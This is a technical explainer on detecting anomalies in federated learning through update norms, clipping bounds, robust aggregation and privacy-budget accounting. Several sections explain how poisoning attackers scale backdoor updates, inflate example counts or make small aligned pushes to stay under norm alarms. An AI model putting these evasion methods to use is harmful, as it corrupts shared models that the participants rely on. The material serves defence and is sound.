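# Monitoring federated learning for anomalies through gradient norms, privacy budgets and contribution rates

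## How federated training works and what the coordinator can measure

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or volunteers' computers. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model. A central server, the coordinator, combines these changes into a new version and sends it to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type on their phones is excellent training data for a keyboard model, but it includes private information such as passwords. Google and Apple have since trained keyboard models this way, and groups of hospitals and banks have used the method on records they would not pool.

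The coordinator's operators never see the data behind an update, so they cannot check directly whether a hospital mislabelled its scans or a participant made up its numbers. They have to rely on indirect measurements, four of which matter here: the size of updates, the privacy budget spent, how often and how usefully clients contribute, and how long each round takes.

### One round, step by step

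The server starts a round by picking clients from those that meet certain conditions; a phone typically has to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends the selected clients the current model and a training program, and each client runs the program on its own data and reports the result. The server aggregates the reports, often dropping the slowest clients once enough others have reported, and applies the combined change to the shared model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives this sequence as the common template. A model trained on phones typically needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

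The standard rule for combining the reports is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed along with the name. Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters (the long list of numbers that training adjusts) at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ for client $k$'s version after local training. Let $n_k$ be the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ the total over all clients that report. The new shared model is the weighted mean

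$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

Suppose one client holds 100 examples and another holds 300. Their weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so if a parameter ends at 2.0 on the first client and 4.0 on the second, the shared model gets 3.5. The coordinator cannot count examples it never sees, so a client that overstates $n_k$ gets too much influence over the average. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) weights all clients equally in its main version, which prevents a client from gaining influence this way.

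### The update and its length

A client's update is the model it ends with minus the model it received, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server can average these updates and add the result to the old model, which is equivalent to averaging the clients' models. Reddi and colleagues treat the averaged update, with its sign reversed, as a "pseudo-gradient" that the server can pass to any standard optimiser.

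The update norm is the length of the update as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An update that moves one parameter by 3 and another by 4 has norm 5. Researchers working on federated monitoring often call this the "gradient norm", which is a little misleading. A gradient describes how steeply the model's error rises at a single setting of the parameters. An ordinary training step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate $\eta$, and subtracts the result from the parameters. If a client takes exactly one step on all its data, its update is $-\eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is its gradient, so the update norm is $\eta$ times the gradient norm.

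In federated averaging, clients usually take many steps before reporting. A client that makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of $B$ examples takes $u_k = E n_k / B$ steps, and it computes each gradient at the point where the previous step left the model:

$$\Delta_k = -\eta \sum_{j=0}^{u_k-1} g_k(w_{k,j}).$$

Here $w_{k,j}$ is client $k$'s model after $j$ steps. The length of this sum depends on the number of steps and on whether they point in the same direction or cancel. Suppose two honest phones each make one pass over their data with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 10, and gradient norms of at most 2. The phone with 50 examples takes 5 steps and can move the model by at most 1, while the phone with 500 examples takes 50 steps and can move it by up to 10. Over many local steps, a client's model also moves towards what suits its own data and away from what suits all clients, which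 is called client drift. A long update may therefore come from an honest client that took many steps on unusual data.

### Phones and organisations

Cross-device training runs on phones and similar devices, with populations in the millions or more. Cross-silo training joins organisations, usually no more than a hundred, according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022). The first four rows below follow Avent and colleagues, and the last row shows what they imply for monitoring.

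| | Many phones (cross-device) | A few organisations (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Up to 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | Every client has a name or identifier |
| Participation | Each client probably takes part once per task | A client may take part in every round |
| Availability | A fraction at any time; 5% or more drop out of a round | Almost all clients, almost always |
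| Usable record | Statistics for whole rounds | A history for each client |

A single corrupted client is also more dangerous in a small group. A corrupted hospital in a group of five can attack in every round and, if clients are weighted equally, supplies a fifth of every average, whereas one corrupted phone among millions has little effect.

### What can go wrong

Many problems in federated training are accidental. Phones lose their connection or finish too late, a bug in an app inverts every image before training, or users attach the wrong labels. The coordinator then receives either an unusual update or no update. Avent and colleagues expect such failures to do less damage than attacks but think they may happen more often.

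An attacker can deliberately poison the model by corrupting a client's data and letting the training program run normally, or by skipping the training and writing any update they choose. Some attackers want the model to fail on all kinds of input. Security researchers study the worst case as a Byzantine attack, in which the corrupted clients may send anything. If those clients can also see honest updates, they can match the size and spread of those updates, which makes a check on size much less effective.

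In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to misbehave on chosen inputs, for instance to label green cars as birds, without changing how it handles other inputs. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so a coordinator that monitors only accuracy will miss the attack.

Free riders want the finished model, or a reward for taking part, without doing the work. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes them as deceptive participants who leave most of the training to others. A lazy free rider sends the model back unchanged, so its update is zero and easy to spot. A more careful one adds random numbers of a plausible size to the model before returning it.

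One actor can also pose as many clients, which is called a Sybil attack. This multiplies the attacker's weight in the average and lets it spread one large change over many small updates. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's phone system, which uses Android's remote attestation to check that devices and apps are genuine. This helps against fake phones, but the designers left open the case of one operator running many real, unmodified phones.

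Finally, the coordinator may be dishonest. Its operator could search individual updates for traces of private data. It could also fill a round with fake clients, subtract their known updates from the total and recover the update of the one real client. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists scalable defences against such fake clients as an open problem, and notes that the systems of the time gave clients little way to verify what the server did.

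Anomalies are hard to detect because of heterogeneity, the legitimate differences between clients in data, hardware and connection. A children's hospital has different scans from a cancer centre, and an old phone is slower than a new one. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that attackers can exploit skewed local updates to manipulate the shared model. But a rule that treats every unusual update as an attack will exclude the clients whose data the model most lacks.

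### Clipping, noise and encryption

Three common protections change what a coordinator can measure. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit $C$ down to that limit and keeps its direction:

$$\Delta_k \rightarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right).$$

Clipping scales down any update whose norm exceeds a set limit, which bounds how much any one client can add to a round's total. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), which has norm 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while an update of norm 0.5 is unchanged. Clipping does not change an update's direction, so a clipped update can still push the model in a harmful direction.

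Differential privacy is a guarantee about the output of training: adding or removing one client's data changes the probability of any result only slightly. Formally, a randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one client and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D') \in S) + \delta .$$

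At $\varepsilon = 1$, no result can become more than about 2.7 times as likely because a given client took part, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. Smaller values mean stronger privacy. The usual recipe is to clip every update, add the clipped updates together and mix in random noise large enough to mask any single client. (The definition also works for single records in place of whole clients, which gives a weaker promise when one client holds many records.)

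Secure aggregation is a form of encryption that lets the coordinator learn only the sum of the updates. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, clients mask their updates before upload, the coordinator adds up the masked versions, and the clients then reveal just enough secret information to unmask the total. This protects clients from a curious operator, but it also prevents the operator from inspecting individual updates, where most checks for poisoning would start. Clients must also clip their own updates, and the operator has to trust that they did so unless they attach a cryptographic proof that their updates respect the limit.

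### The four signals

The **update norm** is the easiest of the four to compute. When the coordinator can see individual updates, it measures each norm itself, so a client cannot misreport it, but a client can still send a malicious update scaled to an ordinary length. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator can compute only the norm of the sum, and any individual norm that a client reports is unverified. The norm of the sum is a poor substitute for individual norms because updates in opposite directions cancel.

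The **privacy budget** is a cap on total privacy loss, usually a value of $\varepsilon$ at a given $\delta$. The coordinator calculates the loss so far from the noise level, the clipping limit, the number of rounds and how often one client can take part, not from the updates themselves. The figure therefore rises predictably whether or not anyone is poisoning the model. An unexpected value points to a departure from the planned process, such as extra rounds or clients that return sooner than the rules allow. The coordinator is best placed to falsify the figure, because it could add less noise than it declares. In designs where clients add the noise themselves, the total may contain too little noise if some drop out or cheat.

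**Contribution rate** can mean the *delivery rate*, which is the share of rounds a client was selected for in which it returned an accepted update. A hospital that is selected 20 times and returns 15 accepted updates has a rate of 75%. The coordinator can track this rate for named organisations, but for anonymous phones it can usually record only the share of each round's clients that reported. A client cannot easily fake a delivery, but it can deliver a useless update, so a free rider that returns an accepted update every time it is selected will have a perfect rate.

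The *contribution value* is how much a client's update improves the model. One way to estimate it is to average the round's updates with and without that client and compare the resulting models' errors on test data. If the error is 0.50 without the client and 0.48 with it, the contribution value is 0.02. Measuring this directly requires the coordinator to see individual updates and have suitable test data, which can be hard to get because federated learning is designed for data that can't be collected in one place. Clients can game the score if they know the test. A backdoored update may also score well without gaming the test, because it improves the model on everything except the attacker's chosen inputs. The operator's choice of test data can also shift the scores, which matters when rewards depend on them.

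**Round duration** is the time from the start of a round to when the coordinator stops accepting updates. The coordinator measures it with its own clock, so clients cannot misreport it, though they can lengthen it by stalling. Outsiders have to rely on the operator's logs. The duration also depends on the coordinator's settings. In the system of Bonawitz and colleagues, selection lasts until enough devices have joined or a time limit expires, and a round fails if too few report in time. If the deadline is fixed, the duration does not show how late the slow clients were. If the coordinator selects spare clients and closes the round once enough have answered, a few very slow clients may not affect the duration.

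Some current systems produce these signals in a different form. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the design Google now uses for its Android keyboard, in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. Training then runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, sealed hardware that lets outsiders verify which code is running. A public log lists the programs that may decrypt the data, so auditors can inspect how each program limits privacy loss without relying on the operator's account. The operator sees which uploads each round uses but not their contents. Phones send no updates, so the only delivery to track is the initial upload, and the length of a round depends on the servers. The privacy guarantee depends on the hardware, which has known weaknesses.

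### Detection and false alarms

A monitor uses a threshold to decide what to flag, for example every update whose norm exceeds some value. The detection rate is the share of bad updates or clients that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest ones that it flags. Changing the threshold to catch more attackers generally flags more honest clients too, so evaluating a monitor requires both rates.

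The proportion of attackers also affects how many of a detection rule's alarms are false. With 1,000 honest clients and 10 poisoners, a rule with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 9 poisoners and 50 honest clients, so about 85% of the clients it flags would be honest.

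## What mathematics guarantees about limits on update size

Clipping protects a model even when nobody has identified the attacker. The coordinator shrinks every update to a length of at most $C$, which limits each client's direct effect on a round, whatever the client sends. This limit is easy to calculate, but an attacker can still do a good deal of harm within it over many rounds.

### The most that clipped updates can do

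Suppose $n$ clients report in a round, $m$ of them are hostile, and all have equal weight. Write $\tilde\Delta_k$ for client $k$'s update after clipping. A sum of vectors is never longer than their separate lengths added together, so the hostile clients' part of the average satisfies

$$\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\ \text{hostile}} \tilde\Delta_k \right\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\ \text{hostile}} \|\tilde\Delta_k\| \;\le\; \frac{mC}{n}.$$

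If every honest update is already shorter than the limit, clipping leaves them unchanged, and hostile clients can move the average by at most their share of the group times the limit. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) opens a longer proof with this argument.

When a coordinator averages updates from 100 clients and limits each update's length to 1, one hostile client can move the average by 0.01 in a round. If it pushes in the same direction for 500 rounds, its pushes add up to 5, which is five times the longest update the coordinator accepts from any client in one round.

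These figures measure the shift from the average that would result if the hostile clients had sent all-zero updates. Measured from the average of the honest clients' clipped updates, the shift can reach $2mC/n$, because a hostile client can send an update of the maximum length in the opposite direction to everyone else's. The final model can also differ by more than the total of 5, because honest clients compute each new update from a model that the attacker has already shifted. Their updates tend to pull the model back when the error surface is a simple bowl, but on the irregular surface of a neural network, a small early shift can lead later honest updates to a different solution.

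When clients have unequal weights, hostile clients contribute at most their total weight times $C$. *SI-ChainFL* (2026), a design for training on high-speed rail data, includes this general form of the bound. In federated averaging, a client's weight depends on the number of examples it reports, and clipping doesn't correct a false count. If 99 honest clients hold 100 examples each and an attacker claims 9,900, the attacker has half the total weight and can move the average by $0.5C$ instead of $0.01C$.

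### Why a one-round takeover needs a huge update

Without clipping, a single client can replace the shared model outright. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced this attack as "model replacement" and worked out the update it needs. Let $w_t$ be the current model and $X$ the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to receive next. With equal weights, the attacker needs

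$$w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\Delta_{\text{attacker}} + \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_k\Big) = X,$$

and solving for its own update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = n\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_k \;\approx\; n\,(X - w_t).$$

The last step relies on honest updates largely cancelling one another late in training. Averaging divides the attacker's update by $n$, so the attacker first multiplies it by $n$. If $X$ is about as far from the current model as an ordinary client's model is, the multiplied update is about $n$ times the normal length. With 100 clients and typical norms near 1, its norm would be near 100, and almost any alarm on update norms would catch it. Clipping updates to a norm of 1 would cut its effect to a hundredth of the intended move.

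The multiple depends on how far the server moves the model each round. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' formula, it is the total number of registered clients divided by the server's learning rate. Their image task had 100 clients and a learning rate of 1, and their word-prediction task had about 80,000 clients and a learning rate of 800, so the multiple was about 100 in both. The multiple equals the number of clients per round only when the server completely replaces the old model with the average of the new ones.

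An attacker can use a smaller update by choosing an $X$ close to the current model or by covering only part of the distance to it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a backdoored model and then scales the update up to the maximum length $S$ that the detector allows. In a round of 100 clients, with $X$ at a distance of 1 and $S = 10$, this update moves the model a tenth of the way to $X$.

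Colluding clients can also share the scaling, so ten attackers among 100 clients each need a multiple of only 10. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) gives the multiple as one divided by the attacker's share of the total weight, when clients are weighted by example count and the server learning rate is 1. The attacker who claimed 9,900 examples therefore needs only to double its update rather than multiply it by 100, which might not trigger a norm alarm. The absence of an alarm is good evidence against a takeover only if the coordinator also controls the clients' weights.

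### Small pushes in one direction

A norm measures an update's length, not its direction. The updates (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) both have norm 1, although they cancel out. A patient attacker can therefore keep every update at an ordinary length and build up the effect over many rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes this gradual approach as more realistic than model replacement, though it notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest clients keep training.

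The pushes are hard to see in a single round because the noise in honest updates is larger. As a rough example, suppose each honest update carries random noise of length about 1, because clients train on small samples of their data. Averaging 100 such updates leaves noise of about 0.1, ten times the attacker's push of 0.01. But independent noise partly cancels between rounds, so its total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the total of aligned pushes grows in direct proportion to the number of rounds. If honest clients do nothing to correct the pushes, both totals are about 1 after 100 rounds. After 500 rounds, the noise totals about 2.2 and the pushes total 5.

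### Why a rule needs to remember each client

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume that all honest clients draw on the same kind of data, so that their gradients differ only by random noise with variance at most $\sigma^2$. The hostile clients are the same ones throughout and can see everything the honest clients compute. The theorem covers every rule whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names separately in each round. For any such rule there is a training problem, with a smooth bowl-shaped error surface of curvature at least $\mu$, on which the expected error after $t$ rounds is at least of the order of

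$$\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

"Of the order of" here means up to a fixed constant. More training does not remove this error, which grows without limit as the surface gets flatter. The proof requires at least $4(1+\log t)$ hostile clients (29 for 500 rounds), so it does not formally cover the lone attacker above.

This family includes any rule that uses only the current round's updates, such as clipping followed by averaging, the median, and the trimmed mean (which discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging). It also includes rules that store every past update but cannot link them to the clients that sent them. The introduction to the 2020 paper says the result proves that procedures without history will diverge when attackers coordinate across rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) interprets it more carefully, as a limit on what such methods can guarantee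 rather than a claim that they fail on every problem. The theorem supports the narrower interpretation, since it shows only that there is a problem on which such a method fails.

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum on the client's side. Each client sends a running average $h_k$ of its gradients instead of the latest gradient $g_k$:

$$h_k \leftarrow \beta h_k + (1-\beta)\, g_k .$$

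With $\beta = 0.9$ and independent noise, the noise variance in the running average settles at one-nineteenth of its original value. A constant push keeps its full size, so it becomes easier to distinguish from the noise. Combined with a suitable aggregation rule, momentum lets the error shrink towards zero as training continues, provided the honest clients still share the same kind of data. However, ignoring constants, the proved rate implies that 10 attackers among 100 clients make training take about 11 times as many rounds to reach a given accuracy.

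The aggregation rule they pair with momentum is centred clipping. It limits each update's distance from a reference point $v$, usually the previous round's result, instead of its distance from zero:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} (\Delta_k - v)\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k - v\|}\right).$$

In this formula, $\Delta_k$ is the update client $k$ sends, and $\tau$ is the maximum allowed distance from $v$. Suppose all honest updates lie within a distance of 1 from (10, 0). Ordinary clipping needs a limit of 11 to leave them unchanged, which allows one attacker among 100 clients to shift the average by up to 0.11. Centred clipping with $v$ = (10, 0) and $\tau = 1$ also leaves them unchanged but limits the shift to 0.01.

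The guarantee holds for up to 10% hostile clients, but its constants are far too loose for setting an alarm. The bound on the squared error includes a term equal to 4,000 times the hostile share times the squared distance between honest updates. With 1% hostile clients, this term is 40 times the squared distance. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing how the error scales.

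This theory fits phones badly, because a phone that takes part only once has no history to average. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different clients are hostile in every round, the lower bound applies to all algorithms, with or without memory. Random selection adds another difficulty, because hostile clients who are a minority overall can be a majority of those picked for a round. If 20 of 100 clients are hostile and the server picks 10 at random, the chance of picking at least six hostile ones is about 0.4%. Over 500 rounds, that should happen about twice. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) addresses this by having the server store each client's last running average and include the stored values for clients it did not pick, which keeps the attackers in the minority.

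Clipping still gives weak protection in such a round, because six attackers among ten can move the average by at most $0.6C$. A median offers no comparable protection once attackers hold the majority. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tested an attack in which hostile clients wait until they hold a majority and then push the model back to its starting point. None of the robust aggregation rules tested withstood it without clipping. The thesis also found that a poorly chosen limit slows training and warns that other attacks might hurt clipped methods more than unclipped ones.

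### The error that remains when honest clients differ

Momentum removes random noise but not lasting differences between clients. A children's hospital, for example, has unusual scans in every round, so a long record of unusual updates does not prove an attack.

A small example shows that no rule can solve this problem. Suppose 100 hospitals are fitting a single number $w$. The data at 90 of them favour $w = 0$, and the other ten report data that favour $w = 10$. The best answer for the honest hospitals is the average, 1, if the ten are honest, and 0 if they are lying. The coordinator receives exactly the same updates in both cases, so whatever number it picks will be at least 0.5 away from the best answer in one of them, however many rounds it runs and whatever algorithm it uses.

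Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove the general version in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Suppose the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average is at most $G^2$, and a share $m/n$ of clients is hostile. Then for any algorithm there are smooth, bowl-shaped problems on which the expected squared gradient at the final model is at least on the order of $(m/n)\,G^2$. The squared gradient is zero at the best model, so this bound limits how close any algorithm can be guaranteed to get. In the hospital example, $G^2$ is 9 and the hostile share is 0.1, which gives 0.9. The unavoidable squared gradient there is 0.25, a little over a quarter of that.

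The same paper describes the mimic attack, which exploits these differences by having all the hostile clients copy one honest client's update. Each copy has the length and direction of a genuine update, so a filter that checks updates individually cannot distinguish it from an honest one. If five attackers in a group of 25 copy the same honest client, that client's data get 24% of the weight instead of the 5% they would have among the 20 honest clients alone.

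Karimireddy and colleagues respond with bucketing, in which the server averages updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. Groups of two halve the variance between honest inputs, but they can double the share of hostile inputs, since one attacker contaminates a whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that the variance is reduced only on average over the random groupings, so an unlucky grouping may not reduce it at all.

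Later work has made the limits more exact. A fixed cap on the differences between clients is unrealistic for some simple problems, including ordinary least-squares regression, where the differences can grow as the model moves away from the solution. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore allow the average squared difference to be as large as $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, where $\nabla f$ is the honest clients' average gradient and $B$ sets how fast the differences grow with it. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

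$$\frac{m}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that below this point the excess error on the worst problems is at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{m}{n-(2+B^2)\,m}\cdot G^2 .$$

With $B = 0$, the tolerable share of attackers is the usual one half. With $B^2 = 2$, it falls to a quarter, and the damage rises steeply as the share of attackers approaches that limit. Among 100 clients, the middle fraction is then 1/6 with 10 attackers, 1 with 20 and 6 with 24.

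Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the error into a part that further training removes and a part that always remains. They prove lower bounds for both parts and build methods that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors.

The latest refinement comes from Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. They rate an aggregation rule by a number $\kappa$: the squared error of its output, measured from the honest average, is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared spread of the honest updates. Without momentum, the error that remains after long training is of the order of

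$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2 + G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

Momentum removes the $\sigma^2$ part, which comes from noise, and leaves the $G^2$ part, which comes from differences between clients. Ruan and colleagues prove that neither result can be improved for rules described only by $\kappa$. Their proof uses a rule whose error stays within the permitted size in every round but builds up into a steady drift, much as an attacker's small aligned pushes do. Every rule has a $\kappa$ of at least $m/(n-2m)$, and substituting that value into the $G^2$ part gives the same fraction that Allouah and colleagues found. Robust rules also distort the average when every update is honest.

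An exception arises when a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, because all honest gradients then shrink to zero at the solution and $G$ is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best model despite attackers, as long as $B^2$ multiplied by the hostile share stays below a small constant that depends on the aggregation rule. Honest clients may therefore differ less when there are more attackers. The same researchers expect $G$ to be zero in most realistic deep-learning tasks, but it is not when clients need different answers to the same input, as two keyboard users might after typing the same words.

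### Limiting influence and flagging clients

The bound $mC/n$ limits how much an update can count without requiring a judgement about who is hostile, so it produces no false accusations. An alarm that only notifies staff provides no such bound, because the update enters the average at full length. Rejecting every update longer than $C$ restores the bound, with $n$ now counting only the accepted updates, but honest clients lose more of their influence than under clipping. With a limit of 1, clipping shortens an honest update of length 1.1 by about 9%, while rejection removes its influence entirely.

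In the hospital example, the coordinator cannot tell whether the ten hospitals that prefer a value of 10 are honest or lying. Suppose each hospital's update is the difference between its preferred value and the current one, and the limit $C$ is 1. Training then settles at about 0.11, where the small updates from the 90 hospitals that prefer 0 balance the ten clipped updates. If the ten are lying, clipping has limited the error to 0.11, compared with 1 for plain averaging. If they are honest, the right answer was 1, and clipping has wrongly suppressed most of their influence. Excluding them would give exactly 0. A higher limit would favour the ten hospitals and a lower one the other 90, so the choice of $C$ depends on which error would be worse.

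Clipping can also hide the large norms that would reveal an attack. With a limit of 1, an update of norm 100 meant to take over the model and an honest update of norm 1.1 both have norm 1 after clipping, so a server that flags clients by norm has to record the norms before it clips. When clients clip their own updates, an attacker can keep its update at the limit, which the server has to announce to every client.

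*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness of a fixed limit. Suppose every honest client sends the same update of length 10 and the limit is 1. The clipped average then misses their true average by 9, even though the honest updates are identical. A fixed limit therefore caps the attackers' influence but cannot ensure that the result stays close to the honest clients' average.

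Allouah and colleagues instead set a new limit each round, based on the lengths of the updates received. To tolerate 10 attackers among 100 clients, their method shortens the 18 longest updates to the length of the 19th. The average can then never be longer than the longest honest update, and the underlying rule's $\kappa$ at most triples. When the share of attackers is close to the breaking point, the method can beat the 2023 lower bound because, unlike the earlier theorem, it assumes that training starts from a model at which the honest gradients are already small. This advantage disappears if the starting model is bad.

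## What the privacy budget records, by proof and by audit

If clipping prevents any client from changing a round's total by more than $C$, the coordinator can calculate how much noise would hide any one client and how much privacy is lost in each round. A program called a privacy accountant adds up these losses, and operators compare the total with the privacy budget.

### Adding up the cost of taking part

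Suppose the coordinator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $sC$ to every parameter of the sum of clipped updates, where $s$ is the noise multiplier. To tell whether a particular client took part, an observer must then detect a shift of at most $C$ in the sum despite noise of size $sC$.

The privacy loss of a published result $y$ measures how strongly $y$ points to the client's presence:

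$$L = \ln \frac{P(y \text{ with the client})}{P(y \text{ without the client})}.$$

When the client shifts the sum by the full $C$, $L$ follows a bell curve with mean $1/(2s^2)$ and variance $1/s^2$. The mean is the cost of one participation:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2s^2}.$$

This measure is called zero-concentrated differential privacy. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the general rule that a shift of $\mu$ standard deviations uses $\mu^2/2$ of the privacy budget, and here $\mu$ is $1/s$.

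Each round uses fresh noise, so the costs add up, and a client that takes part $T$ times has $\rho = T/(2s^2)$. Rounds it sits out cost it nothing. To turn $\rho$ into the more familiar $\varepsilon$, the accountant needs the chance that the total loss exceeds $\varepsilon$. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, bound that chance by $e^{-(\varepsilon-\rho)^2/4\rho}$. Setting the bound equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

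$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With $s = 10$ each participation costs 0.005, and with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ the totals are:

| Participations | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 3.97 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.76 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 8.43 |

Doubling the participations from 50 to 100 raises $\varepsilon$ by less than half, because the square-root term dominates while $\rho$ is small.

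The formula overestimates $\varepsilon$. After 50 participations it gives 3.97, while an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 3.31, so two accountants can report different values of $\varepsilon$ for the same training run. The definition of privacy matters even more. If the guarantee must hold when one client's update replaces another's, the sum can shift by $2C$ and each participation uses four times as much of the privacy budget.

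### What the total responds to

The privacy accountant records the same 0.005 for an honest update, a backdoored update and a free rider's all-zero update, because it calculates every client's privacy loss from the largest update norm the limit allows.

Google's software for federated training handles privacy protection and corrupted updates separately. TensorFlow's *tff.learning.dp_aggregator* takes a noise multiplier and an expected number of clients per round, and its documentation refers developers to published papers for calculating $\varepsilon$. Another option replaces extremely large values with zero to protect the model from corrupted data.

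The total does respond to departures from the plan:

- **Extra participation.** A hospital with permission for 50 participations that takes part 80 times reaches an $\varepsilon$ of 5.10 instead of 3.97.
- **Changed settings.** Halving the noise multiplier from 10 to 5 quadruples the cost of every later participation.
- **Restarts.** If an operator abandons a run after 50 participations and trains again on the same clients for another 50, the combined $\varepsilon$ is 5.76. An accountant that starts again from zero would report 3.97.
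- **Unauthorised queries.** Any extra statistic that someone computes from the same data and releases with noise adds its own cost. If the query bypasses the accountant, the total doesn't move, so the operator also has to compare it with a log of everything that left the system.

An alert on the rate of spending can catch these problems before the budget runs out. It should track $\rho$ rather than $\varepsilon$. In the example above, the first participation adds 0.53 to $\varepsilon$ and the hundredth adds only 0.03, although both add the same amount to $\rho$, so an alert on changes in $\varepsilon$ would trigger too easily early on and hardly at all later. Suppose a client should take part once a day, which adds 0.035 to $\rho$ each week at $s = 10$. If $\rho$ rises by 0.07 in a week, the client may have taken part twice as often, or someone may have lowered the noise multiplier to about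 7.1. The operator has to check the logs to find out which.

### Hard stops and running totals

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, define two tools for tracking privacy loss in a process that isn't fully planned in advance. A privacy filter takes a budget, checks the settings used so far, and halts the process before the loss exceeds the budget. A privacy odometer has no budget and reports an upper bound on the loss after every round.

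Under a filter with a budget of $\rho = 0.5$, a client has 0.25 left after 50 participations at a noise multiplier of $s = 10$. If the operator then lowers $s$ to 5, each participation uses 0.02 and the filter allows 12 more. It has to refuse the thirteenth before the client's update enters a sum, because nobody can take back a published result.

Most theorems about total privacy loss assume that the operator fixed the number of rounds and the noise levels in advance. In practice, operators check the model's accuracy before deciding whether to continue. Rogers and colleagues prove that the simplest rule, adding up the $\varepsilon$ of every step, remains valid when operators choose settings during training. But the bound it gives is looser than necessary. For 100 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it gives a total of 10, while the standard sharper theorem gives about 6.3 with an added failure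 probability of $10^{-6}$.

The sharper theorem cannot simply be applied to whatever settings the operator ended up using, because its high-probability bound holds at a round fixed in advance. The actual privacy loss rises and falls, so someone who chooses when to stop can stop when it is high. Rogers and colleagues build a filter that matches the sharper theorem up to constants. They also prove that an odometer must do slightly worse than a filter in some cases. Their odometer is worse by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\log\log n}$ for $n$ records, or about 1.6 for a million records, ignoring constants.

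Later work has made hard stops more practical. *DDUO* (2021), a tool that tracks privacy loss while a program runs, includes filters that halt the computation at the limit. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) describes accounting based on Rényi divergence, the family of measures to which $\rho$ belongs, as the state of the art. The paper's reason is that the filters are simple and tight even when every setting depends on earlier results. Operators can therefore keep a running total of $\rho$, provided they fix the budget beforehand.

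An odometer reading is a weaker statement than a budget. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out that a filter, unlike an odometer, guarantees its bound before the process starts. An odometer reading of 4 at the end of training describes that run, but clients had no guarantee beforehand that the run would stop at 4.

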